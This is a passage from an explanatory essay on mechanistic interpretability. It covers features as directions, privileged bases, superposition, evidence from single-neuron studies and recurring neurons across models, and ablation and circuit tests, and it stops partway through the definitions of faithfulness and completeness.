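# Single neurons, whole networks and superposition: how to judge what a neural network has learned

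## Neurons, features and the question of which level to study

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the network does its task well. Engineers choose the task, the data and the procedure, but they don't choose what the finished weights compute, and the trained network comes with no explanation of it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that explanation by examining the network's internal numbers as well as its answers.

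Researchers differ over how much of a network to study at once. Some examine single neurons, while others examine small groups of neurons, whole layers, or the entire network. The choice matters because a network can look orderly at one level and disorderly at another, and because clean findings about single neurons have encouraged conclusions about whole networks.

### Neurons, layers and the two places to look in a transformer

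A neuron multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The result is a single number for each input, called the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the list of a layer's activations for one input is its activation vector. If a layer has two neurons, this vector can be plotted as a point on graph paper. A layer of four thousand neurons needs a space with four thousand axes, one per neuron, but most of the same geometry still applies.

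The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer of the transformer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Both blocks take the residual stream as input and add their output back onto it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leave out a normalisation step and write layer $\ell$ as

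$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Inside the MLP block, the computation is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the residual vector into a much longer one, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and $W_2$ brings the vector back to its original length. A transformer's neurons are the entries of the long vector just after $\sigma$ acts. So researchers can study a transformer's representations in two main places, the MLP neurons and the residual stream, which behave differently.

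### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as a sentence being in French or a picture containing a dog. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, popularised this way of speaking. The paper holds that networks generally encode features as directions in activation space. If two features have directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2$, and each further feature adds a term.

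To measure a feature, one takes the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A neuron in the next layer also takes a dot product, using its incoming weights, so a feature stored as a direction is available to it in a single step. This is one of the main reasons to expect networks to store features as directions. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". A feature that belongs to a single neuron is a special case in which the direction runs along one axis.

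Defining a feature is harder. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, since it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, any property that people understand, would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network may pick up on but no chemist has yet noticed. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. This is a curious choice for a paper about why features don't always match single neurons, since it still treats one neuron per feature as the ideal case.

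The choice of feature can decide the result of an experiment. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The experimenters trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to tell which colour of stone lay on each square. The probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which could have suggested that the network did not encode the board as directions. When the experimenters instead trained probes to tell whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy at the fourth of seven layers rose to 99 per cent.

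Not all features are directions. Language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, and one kind of recurrent network encodes a token's position in concentric shells. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the strong claim that all features are directions from the weak claim that some are. The counterexamples refute the strong claim. Many results support the weak claim, but each applies to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and is little evidence about others.

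### Which axes mean anything

A point's coordinates depend on the axes used to describe it. Switching to different axes is called a change of basis, and a rotation is the simplest kind.

Suppose someone rotates a transformer's whole residual stream by adjusting every matrix that writes to it, and builds the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it. The rotations cancel, so the transformer gives the same output for every input, even though each coordinate of the stream now holds a different number. Nothing in the architecture makes the old coordinates better than the new ones, so there is no reason to expect the 300th coordinate, for example, to mean anything in particular.

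The same trick fails on MLP neurons. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it treats the axes differently from other directions. Axes that the architecture singles out like this are called a privileged basis. According to Elhage and colleagues, it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable if there is a privileged basis. They add that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

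Some recent evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. A circuit is a set of network parts and their connections that together carry out an identifiable computation, in this case making a verb agree with its subject. Circuits built from MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP block's output. That output comes after $W_2$, where no nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates as "neurons", which may have made the neuron level look worse than it is.

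The residual stream has no privileged basis by design, but training can favour some of its axes. In large transformers, a few of its coordinates take values up to twenty times larger than any other, which should not happen if all axes are alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model of 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. When they rotated every matrix in a variant of the model, its loss, the measure of its prediction error, barely changed. They also trained new models with random rotations built in between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original without the oversized coordinates in the stream, so the computation evidently does not need them. The researchers tentatively attribute the effect to Adam, the training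 algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. In the vision network Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, under which a neuron counts as polysemantic only if changing its activation also alters the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts.

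Superposition is the encoding of more features than a layer has dimensions, in directions that partly overlap. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it, though many people use the two words interchangeably. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them using an example with two neurons and two features.

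Let one feature be "contains a dog", with strength $a$, and the other "contains snow", with strength $b$. If each feature has a neuron to itself, the activation vector is $(a, b)$ and both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees. The dog direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), the snow direction becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and the activation vector becomes

$$\big(0.71\,(a-b),\; 0.71\,(a+b)\big).$$

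A picture of a dog without snow raises the activations of both neurons, while a picture of snow without a dog lowers the first and raises the second. Both neurons are therefore polysemantic. But the layer has two dimensions for its two features, and the feature directions are still at right angles (their dot product is zero), so neither feature affects the measurement of the other. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 gives back $a$, and subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 0.71 gives back $b$. These calculations undo the rotation and recover both features, which shows that the polysemanticity here comes from the choice of axes.

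The example assumes that a neuron can have a negative activation. If ReLU acts on the rotated code, the snow picture's (−0.71, 0.71) becomes (0, 0.71), and the same arithmetic now gives 0.5 for dog and 0.5 for snow. Errors like this create an incentive to align features with neurons. But a layer can also avoid the error by adding a constant large enough to keep both activations above zero, so the incentive doesn't guarantee alignment.

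Superposition begins when a third feature has to share the same two neurons. A plane can hold only two directions at right angles to each other, so at least one pair of features must overlap, however the directions are rotated. Measuring one feature in that pair then picks up some of the other whenever both are active, an error called interference.

Published definitions of superposition differ slightly. Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover them, which would include two features at 60 degrees in a plane. *Toy Models of Superposition* requires more features than dimensions, which would exclude that case because a plane has two dimensions. This second definition is more common, and it makes superposition a claim about having too few dimensions.

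Besides superposition, at least three arrangements can make a neuron polysemantic.

1. The features are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons, as in the example above. Training can produce this even when every feature could have had its own neuron. If features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, two of them seldom occur together, and the pull towards the axes may be weaker than the random noise of training. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 by Lecomte and colleagues, which found polysemantic neurons in networks where features did not outnumber neurons. Some tasks even favour mixed neurons. A layer can multiply two numbers by way of the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$, in which case some neurons respond to the sum and others to the difference. An experimenter who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find neurons that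 react to both.

2. The network encodes the feature in some other shape than a direction. Where the days of the week lie around a circle, each axis of the plane takes high values for several neighbouring days, and neither axis stands for any one of them.

3. The network has no features in the ordinary sense and works more like a lookup table. Ten neurons that are each either on or off can tell 1,024 items apart, and each neuron is then on for 512 items that need have nothing in common. Mathematicians have built networks of this kind on paper, but many of the constructions need weights of extreme precision, and ordinary training is unlikely to find them.

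Some directions may also seem polysemantic only because the observer doesn't recognise the concept that connects their triggers. For example, activation along a direction that tracked the entropy of a gas would rise when the gas warmed or when two gases mixed. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics might record these as two unrelated triggers.

Superposition is still the leading explanation for the more extreme cases in language models, where one neuron may respond to both academic citations and Korean text. But Barez and colleagues class it as a hypothesis about large models, because polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. The choice of tools depends on which explanation is right. If the features are only misaligned with individual neurons, a suitable change of basis is enough to find them. If they are in superposition, no change of basis can separate them all, so researchers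 use methods such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

### The dispute over levels

All of this concerns where a network keeps its features. It doesn't settle whether the network as a whole is well organised, and the argument about levels becomes heated over that question. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the belief that networks which perform better, or which engineers scale up, also have better internal representations. They call this belief representational optimism and think most of the field holds it without stating it. By "representation" they mean both a pattern of activations and the weights that produce and use it.

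Kumar and colleagues propose instead that ordinary training tends to produce a fractured entangled representation, or FER. "Fractured" means that the network splits a single concept into redundant pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. "Entangled" means that concepts that should be independent interfere with one another. They imagine a network with one mechanism for counting bricks and another for counting apples, in which the kind of object also affects the count. The opposite is a unified factored representation, or UFR, in which the network represents each concept once, reuses it wherever it applies, and keeps independent concepts separate. They compare FER to spaghetti code, full of copied and slightly altered logic, and UFR to clean modular software. Both kinds of program can pass the same tests, but the spaghetti code would be harder to extend, so they expect FER to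 harm generalisation, creativity and further learning. Their main evidence comes from small networks that produce the same picture in very different ways.

Interpretability researchers often study a single neuron or a small group, and Kumar and colleagues think that this draws attention away from faults that are visible only across the whole network. Their counting example shows that the complaint is sound. If the brick counter and the apple counter each end in a monosemantic neuron, a researcher who examined either one would report a clean counter, and a researcher who examined both might report two successes, even though the fracture is that the network has two separate counters. A well-organised network can also have messy neurons. Rotating a well-organised set of features by 45 degrees, as in the dog and snow example, makes nearly every neuron polysemantic but leaves the organisation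 as good as it was. Whether individual neurons are clean or messy is therefore only weak evidence of how well a network is organised.

The same objection applies to Kumar and colleagues, because a network that looks disorderly might look orderly along different axes. They considered this and thought it unlikely to explain what they saw, partly because of tests that do not depend on the choice of axes. Their method also relies on neurons. In their small networks they can display the complete behaviour of any neuron as an image, and they judge the whole network by looking at all these images together. So the disagreement is more about whether a few neurons, chosen because they are easy to interpret, can represent the rest than about whether to look at neurons at all.

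Which level best reveals what a network has learned depends on whether the question is what the network encodes, what it uses, or how well it is organised. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, which cover the first two questions well. At the first level, a decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than is possible without them. At the second, a decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value accurately. At the third, researchers have identified the direction that represents the feature. At the fourth, the network behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces its activations. At the fifth, changing the feature changes behaviour by the route that the explanation claims. At the sixth, the explanation correctly predicts the results of interventions that were not used to build it. A successful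 probe for "contains a dog" therefore shows that the network encodes this feature, but not whether anything downstream depends on it.

This scale does not measure organisation. A researcher could reach the sixth level by explaining the brick counter perfectly, then do the same for the apple counter, without asking why the network has two counters. To answer that, the researcher would have to compare the mechanisms, checking whether the same parts of the network do the counting in both cases and whether altering one count disturbs something unrelated.

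## What single neurons respond to

Much of the optimism about understanding neural networks began with single neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curved edge, a comic-book character or French text. Researchers have found many such neurons, and a few have passed demanding tests. Whether we can generalise from them to the neurons around them depends on how researchers chose them and what they checked afterwards.

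### Three ways to examine a neuron

The simplest way to study what a neuron responds to is to run many inputs through the network, record the neuron's activation for each, and look at the ten or twenty inputs with the highest values, called its top-activating examples. Something these examples share may be what the neuron detects or may only usually accompany it, and this method can't distinguish the two. If most dogs in a photo collection stand on grass, a dog neuron and a grass neuron may have much the same top examples.

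Feature visualisation avoids this problem by making an image instead of searching for one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjust the image to raise the activation, and repeat. Patterns therefore appear in the finished image because they excited the neuron. Without constraints, however, the procedure tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. To prevent this, researchers penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly before each step to favour patterns that still excite the neuron when moved. Some use a second network that has learned what real pictures look like. This gives the most realistic images, but makes it hard to tell which parts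 reflect the neuron and which reflect the second network.

A single synthetic image can also mislead. For one neuron in Inception v1, the procedure produced an image of eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images at once and optimised them to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The neuron responded mostly to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it most included one of a spoon with dog-like colouring.

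The third method starts from a concept and searches for neurons that predict it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most *k* neurons of a layer. Setting *k* = 1 finds the neuron that best predicts the concept, and raising *k* shows whether a few more neurons predict it better. Testing every set of neurons is impractical, so they first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the concept. They then used an exact search for small *k*, and for larger *k* repeatedly retrained the probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

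They scored probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that have the feature) with recall (the share of inputs with the feature that the probe flags). A perfect score is 1. A poor score at *k* = 1 and a good one at *k* = 3 could mean that three polysemantic neurons share the feature, or that the "feature" is a bundle, as when separate neurons for different sports cover "athlete".

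### Curves, cars and Spider-Man

The best-tested neurons of the early period are the curve detectors of Inception v1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them as neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Feature visualisation produces curves. Photographs that activate a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain worse ones. Artificial drawings of curves also activate the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. Rotating a photograph gradually switches one detector off and the next one on. The other three arguments concern the connections. The incoming weights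 implement a method for finding curves, and later neurons use the detectors to build circles and spirals. When the researchers set weights by hand, following their own explanation, they largely reproduced the detectors' behaviour. Together, these arguments are much stronger evidence than suggestive pictures alone, though the researchers acknowledged that some rare second trigger could still exist.

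The same network also contains a neuron that detects car windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this clean signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, in which the network can share neurons between cars and dogs and still tell them apart later because the two seldom appear together. A researcher who studied only one of these layers would have reported either a tidy car detector or some odd dog neurons, depending on the layer.

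After thousands of hours of such work, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. They also proposed that similar features form in different networks, but called their evidence anecdotal. It consisted of a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, that they had seen in several vision networks.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, a vision model that learned from images paired with text. OpenAI, which built CLIP, publicised a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the character himself. CLIP also has neurons for emotions and for regions of the world, from a hemisphere to a single city. Bau Lab's teaching page *Neuron Interpretation* traces the inspiration for this work to a 2005 study of human patients,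 which reported a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

These neurons show that a single unit can respond to an idea in quite different visual forms. But CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises, and identifies them by combinations of neurons. Goh and colleagues also noticed that a neuron's behaviour sometimes changes abruptly between medium and strong activations, so its strongest responses may be a poor guide to what it usually does.

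### Combinations first, dedicated neurons later

What a single neuron responds to in a language model depends on the neuron's layer. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven open Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers looked for neurons in the early layers that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to "social" or "security" in other phrases. They found many that separated these cases almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The model could still identify "social security" because three of these neurons respond to it and share few other triggers. The sum of their activations was higher for "social security" than for nearly everything else the researchers observed.

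In middle layers, by contrast, one neuron responded to French text, and another responded to the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages that use it. The researchers recorded activations on every token, not just the strongest activations. Switching off such a neuron worsened the model's predictions mainly in the context it responded to. The researchers suggest that a property such as "this is French" is important enough, and present across enough of a passage, to justify its own neuron. Compound words are better suited to sharing neurons, because only one of them can end at any given token.

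Gurnee and colleagues say these middle-layer neurons only appear monosemantic. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and a random sample would miss a second trigger if it were rare enough. They describe another neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they hardly affected the score.

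Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, though this varied a lot. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to find in single neurons as models grew, with little change for parts of speech and compound words. Other features seemed to split in larger models. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting online.

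### Neurons that recur in different models

A neuron that appears in several independently trained networks is less likely to be an accident of a single network. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) calls these Rosetta neurons and counts them in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion.

The researchers fed the same inputs to two models and measured how strongly the activations of each MLP neuron in one correlated with those of every MLP neuron in the other. For language models, they used about 10 million tokens of text. Because different models split text differently, they averaged each neuron's activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's most correlated counterpart. The rule sets no minimum correlation,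 so some matches could be weak. But when they shuffled one model's inputs, the procedure found only about 20 to 100 matches, and the number no longer grew steadily with model size.

With real inputs, the number of matches followed a power law,

$$R \approx c\,N^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\alpha$ lay between about 0.5 and 0.7. Since $\alpha$ is below 1, bigger models have more recurring neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The cleanest comparison uses pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, so that architecture, data and amount of training are the same within each pair. The counts below are from the end of training; the shares follow from them.

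| Model size (parameters) | Neurons | Recurring neurons | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent here is 0.68, so doubling the number of neurons gives about 60 per cent more matches but cuts the share of neurons that match by a fifth.

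Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of limited capacity. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. For each feature, they take the neuron that isolates it best. The score $s_r$ is the variance that the feature contributes to this neuron's activation, divided by the variance from everything else. The network then maximises

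$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that clearing up a muddled feature is worth more than polishing a clean one. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, which gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1 \quad\text{for } r<r_0,$$

and zero for less important features. Adding up these scores gives a total that grows as $r_0^{\beta}$. The total must equal the budget $\kappa N$, so the cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The number of features isolated well enough to match across models grows at the same rate, more slowly than $N$. Meanwhile, features well inside the cutoff become cleaner. The model thus predicts that recurring neurons become more selective with scale while the rest stay mixed.

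The observed exponents would require $\beta$ to be between about 1.4 and 2. Nobody has measured $\beta$ separately, so the model can fit the exponents but doesn't predict them. A simulation reproduced the expected growth, but the researchers had built the model's isolation scores into the simulation, so it mainly shows that their matching method works. The prediction about selectivity is a better test of the model.

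For language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the directions the model uses to predict each token, and checked whether a few tokens stood out sharply. By this measure, recurring neurons became more selective as models grew, while the selectivity of other neurons stayed near zero. For vision models, they showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. The share of recurring neurons that passed this test rose with model size, while the share of other neurons that passed fell. Both measures are proxies, but a third, based on how concentrated a neuron's activity is in rare strong bursts, gave similar results in both kinds of model.

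Recurring neurons were also more specialised in larger Pythia models. Their top examples came more often from code and mathematics, even though all the models had trained on the same mixture of text. One recurring neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model identified JavaScript in a collection of code in six languages with an F1 of 0.98. A non-recurring neuron that had also seemed to detect JavaScript scored 0.09, little better than random choice.

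The one clear exception is DINOv3, a vision model that showed no steady growth in recurring neurons, although its predecessor DINOv2 did. The researchers suspect this is because DINOv3's training adds constraints on its intermediate representations. If so, the scaling law depends on a network's training as well as its size.

### From clean neurons to good representations

As far as it rests on single neurons, the case for representational optimism goes roughly like this:

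1. Some neurons match concepts that people recognise.
2. Similar neurons appear in separately trained networks, so they aren't accidents.
3. Training therefore finds good concepts.
4. Larger networks have more of these neurons, and cleaner ones, so scale improves representations.

The first step is true as worded, since one curve detector is enough to show that such neurons exist. But readers go wrong if they take "some" to mean "typical", because published examples are rarely a random sample. Dravid and colleagues chose their JavaScript neuron because it had the strongest activations among the recurring neurons with JavaScript in their top examples. This is a sensible way to find a good detector, but it doesn't show how many neurons are like it. Dravid and colleagues themselves say that most neurons in large models are not easily interpretable.

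*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) used hospital emergency records to compare the neurons of a network for tabular data with hundreds of diagnostic categories. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons had a statistically significant and selective link to any category. This figure probably understates the number of meaningful neurons, because the statistical test was strict and a neuron that tracked age or blood pressure would not count unless it also tracked a diagnosis.

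The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can make it look simpler than it is. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the final layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, using sentences from four datasets. For neuron 221, any one of three of these datasets would have suggested a neat explanation. The top examples from a question-and-answer site asked about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels showed characters pulling objects out of coats and briefcases.

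The researchers then checked whether this was common. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons, against 14 per cent of the random sets. But they also found one for 82 per cent of random directions, which there is no particular reason to expect to have a special meaning. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

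Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Within one dataset, the sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another. They did find some directions with a more general meaning. For about 1.6 per cent of the neuron-word pairs they tested, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer as the neuron's activation increased in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce.

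An optimist has a good reply to this study. Its "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, which has no privileged basis, so there is little reason for them to mean more than random directions. In vision networks, *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. (Knauer and colleagues also counted coordinates of layer outputs, so the same reply weakens their figure.)

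The reply defends neurons against the comparison with random directions, but it doesn't show that a neuron's top examples are a reliable guide to what it responds to. One early-layer MLP neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied responds to many unrelated phrases, among them "prime factors". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would have called it a German neuron. Dravid and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. The more top images they showed to GPT-5.4, the fewer neurons it judged monosemantic. The gap between recurring and other neurons hardly changed, which supports their comparison, but the absolute percentages are hard to trust because they depend on how many images were shown.

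The evidence for the second step is stronger than it was in 2020. Dravid and colleagues measured correlation, and Olah and colleagues had warned that correlated neurons may still detect different things, such as fur and dogs. Even so, Dravid and colleagues found thousands of matches where chance would produce fewer than a hundred, which is good evidence that separate networks develop similar neurons. But the matches cover a minority of neurons. In the largest Pythia model in the table, about 95 per cent of neurons had no counterpart in a network that differed only in its random seed.

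The third step doesn't follow from the second, because networks that learn from similar data by similar methods could also develop the same faults. If two networks both had the separate brick and apple counters that Kumar and colleagues imagine, the counters would match even though both networks were fractured.

The Pythia models give another reason for doubt, because each pair had fewer matching neurons later in training. Between about 2 billion and 300 billion tokens, the number of matches fell from 9,770 to 5,178 in the 410-million-parameter pair and from 5,192 to 3,156 in the 160-million-parameter pair. Perhaps young networks all learn the same crude statistics of text before they diverge. Since the number of shared neurons fell while the models were still learning, it can't be a simple measure of how good their concepts are.

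An optimist could cite the JavaScript neuron to argue that selectivity matters more than numbers. The researchers chose it using one collection of text, and it also detected JavaScript in another, the kind of check that neuron 221 failed. This is good evidence that the network has a usable concept of JavaScript. It is weaker evidence about how the network is organised, since other parts may detect JavaScript by other means.

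The findings of Dravid and colleagues on scale support both sides. Larger models have more recurring neurons, and those neurons are more selective, but the majority of neurons are not, and their number grows faster. Optimists can object that neurons should not all count equally. In a 160-million-parameter model, switching off the recurring neurons, about 7 per cent of the total, did much more damage than switching off the same number of others. Important features may get neurons of their own while many rare ones share the rest, as the capacity model predicts, though the researchers ran this test only on a small model.

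Optimists can also argue that the messy majority of neurons are the result of superposition, with features that are clean as directions even though no single neuron shows them. Olah and colleagues allowed for this when they said that the understandable unit might be a direction. This is a serious possibility, but it greatly weakens the original inference, because the evidence for good organisation then has to come from methods that can find those directions.

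Feature splitting in larger models is even harder to interpret. Separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, Python constants and shouting may be an improvement, since capitals mean something different in each case. But they could also be the start of a fractured representation, if the network has to learn separately in each context what the cases have in common. The neurons could respond just as selectively either way, so researchers have to change the activity of several neurons and observe the effects to tell which has happened.

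## Small groups of neurons tested by intervention

A neuron can respond to French text without affecting what the network does with French. Later layers may not use its output, or other neurons may carry the same signal, so that removing it makes little difference. To find out what a network uses, researchers change some of its activations and measure how the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

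Ablation removes a neuron's influence by holding its activation at a constant, usually zero or the neuron's average over some dataset. If the output hardly changes, the network may not use the neuron, or another neuron may carry the same signal. In the second case, removing either one can be harmless even if removing both would do serious damage. If the output gets much worse, the network depends on the neuron somehow, but not necessarily because of the concept the neuron seems to detect. An unusual constant can also disrupt later layers by itself.

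Steering is a more specific test. The researcher multiplies a neuron's activation by a chosen factor and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If later layers use the neuron as a sign that the text is French, raising its activation should make French words more likely, not just make the predictions worse.

Ablating or steering neurons one at a time is impractical for searching a whole model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so ablating each one separately would take that many runs for every sentence. Attribution estimates every neuron's effect at once. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives a gradient for each neuron. The gradient is how fast the output would change if that neuron's activation changed slightly. Multiplying it by the size of the activation change being tested gives the neuron's attribution score. These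 estimates are only accurate for small changes, so researchers use attribution to choose candidates and then ablate or steer them.

### Do selective neurons matter more?

An early test of this kind produced an awkward result for anyone who studied neurons because they were easy to interpret. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three image classifiers and asked whether the selective ones mattered more. In the two convolutional networks, a "unit" was one detector applied at every position in the image. They scored each unit by

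$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading. But they had measured selectivity for classes and warned that the result might not extend to features. A curve detector, for example,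 would score low even if it responded only to curves, because curves occur in many classes.

Networks trained to memorise random labels lost accuracy faster as more units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that generalised best withstood this removal better than the five that generalised worst. Good performance can therefore go with less dependence on any particular neuron.

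*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but found that it can badly damage accuracy on a few classes. A unit's selectivity predicted this class-specific damage reasonably well. Both findings can hold because, if a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that serves only one of them can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. How important a unit appears therefore depends on whether the experimenter measures overall accuracy or accuracy on each class.

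Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place. It removes them from a network that has already learned to rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes impairs them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating selective neurons does more harm early in training than later.

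### Testing a circuit

The possibility of spares is one reason to test neurons in groups. A proposed circuit has to pass two tests, which researchers call faithfulness and completeness. Let $m$ be a measure of how well the model does the task. Write $m(M)$ for the whole model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every candidate node ablated, $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\overline{C})$ for the model with only the circuit ablated. Then

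$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

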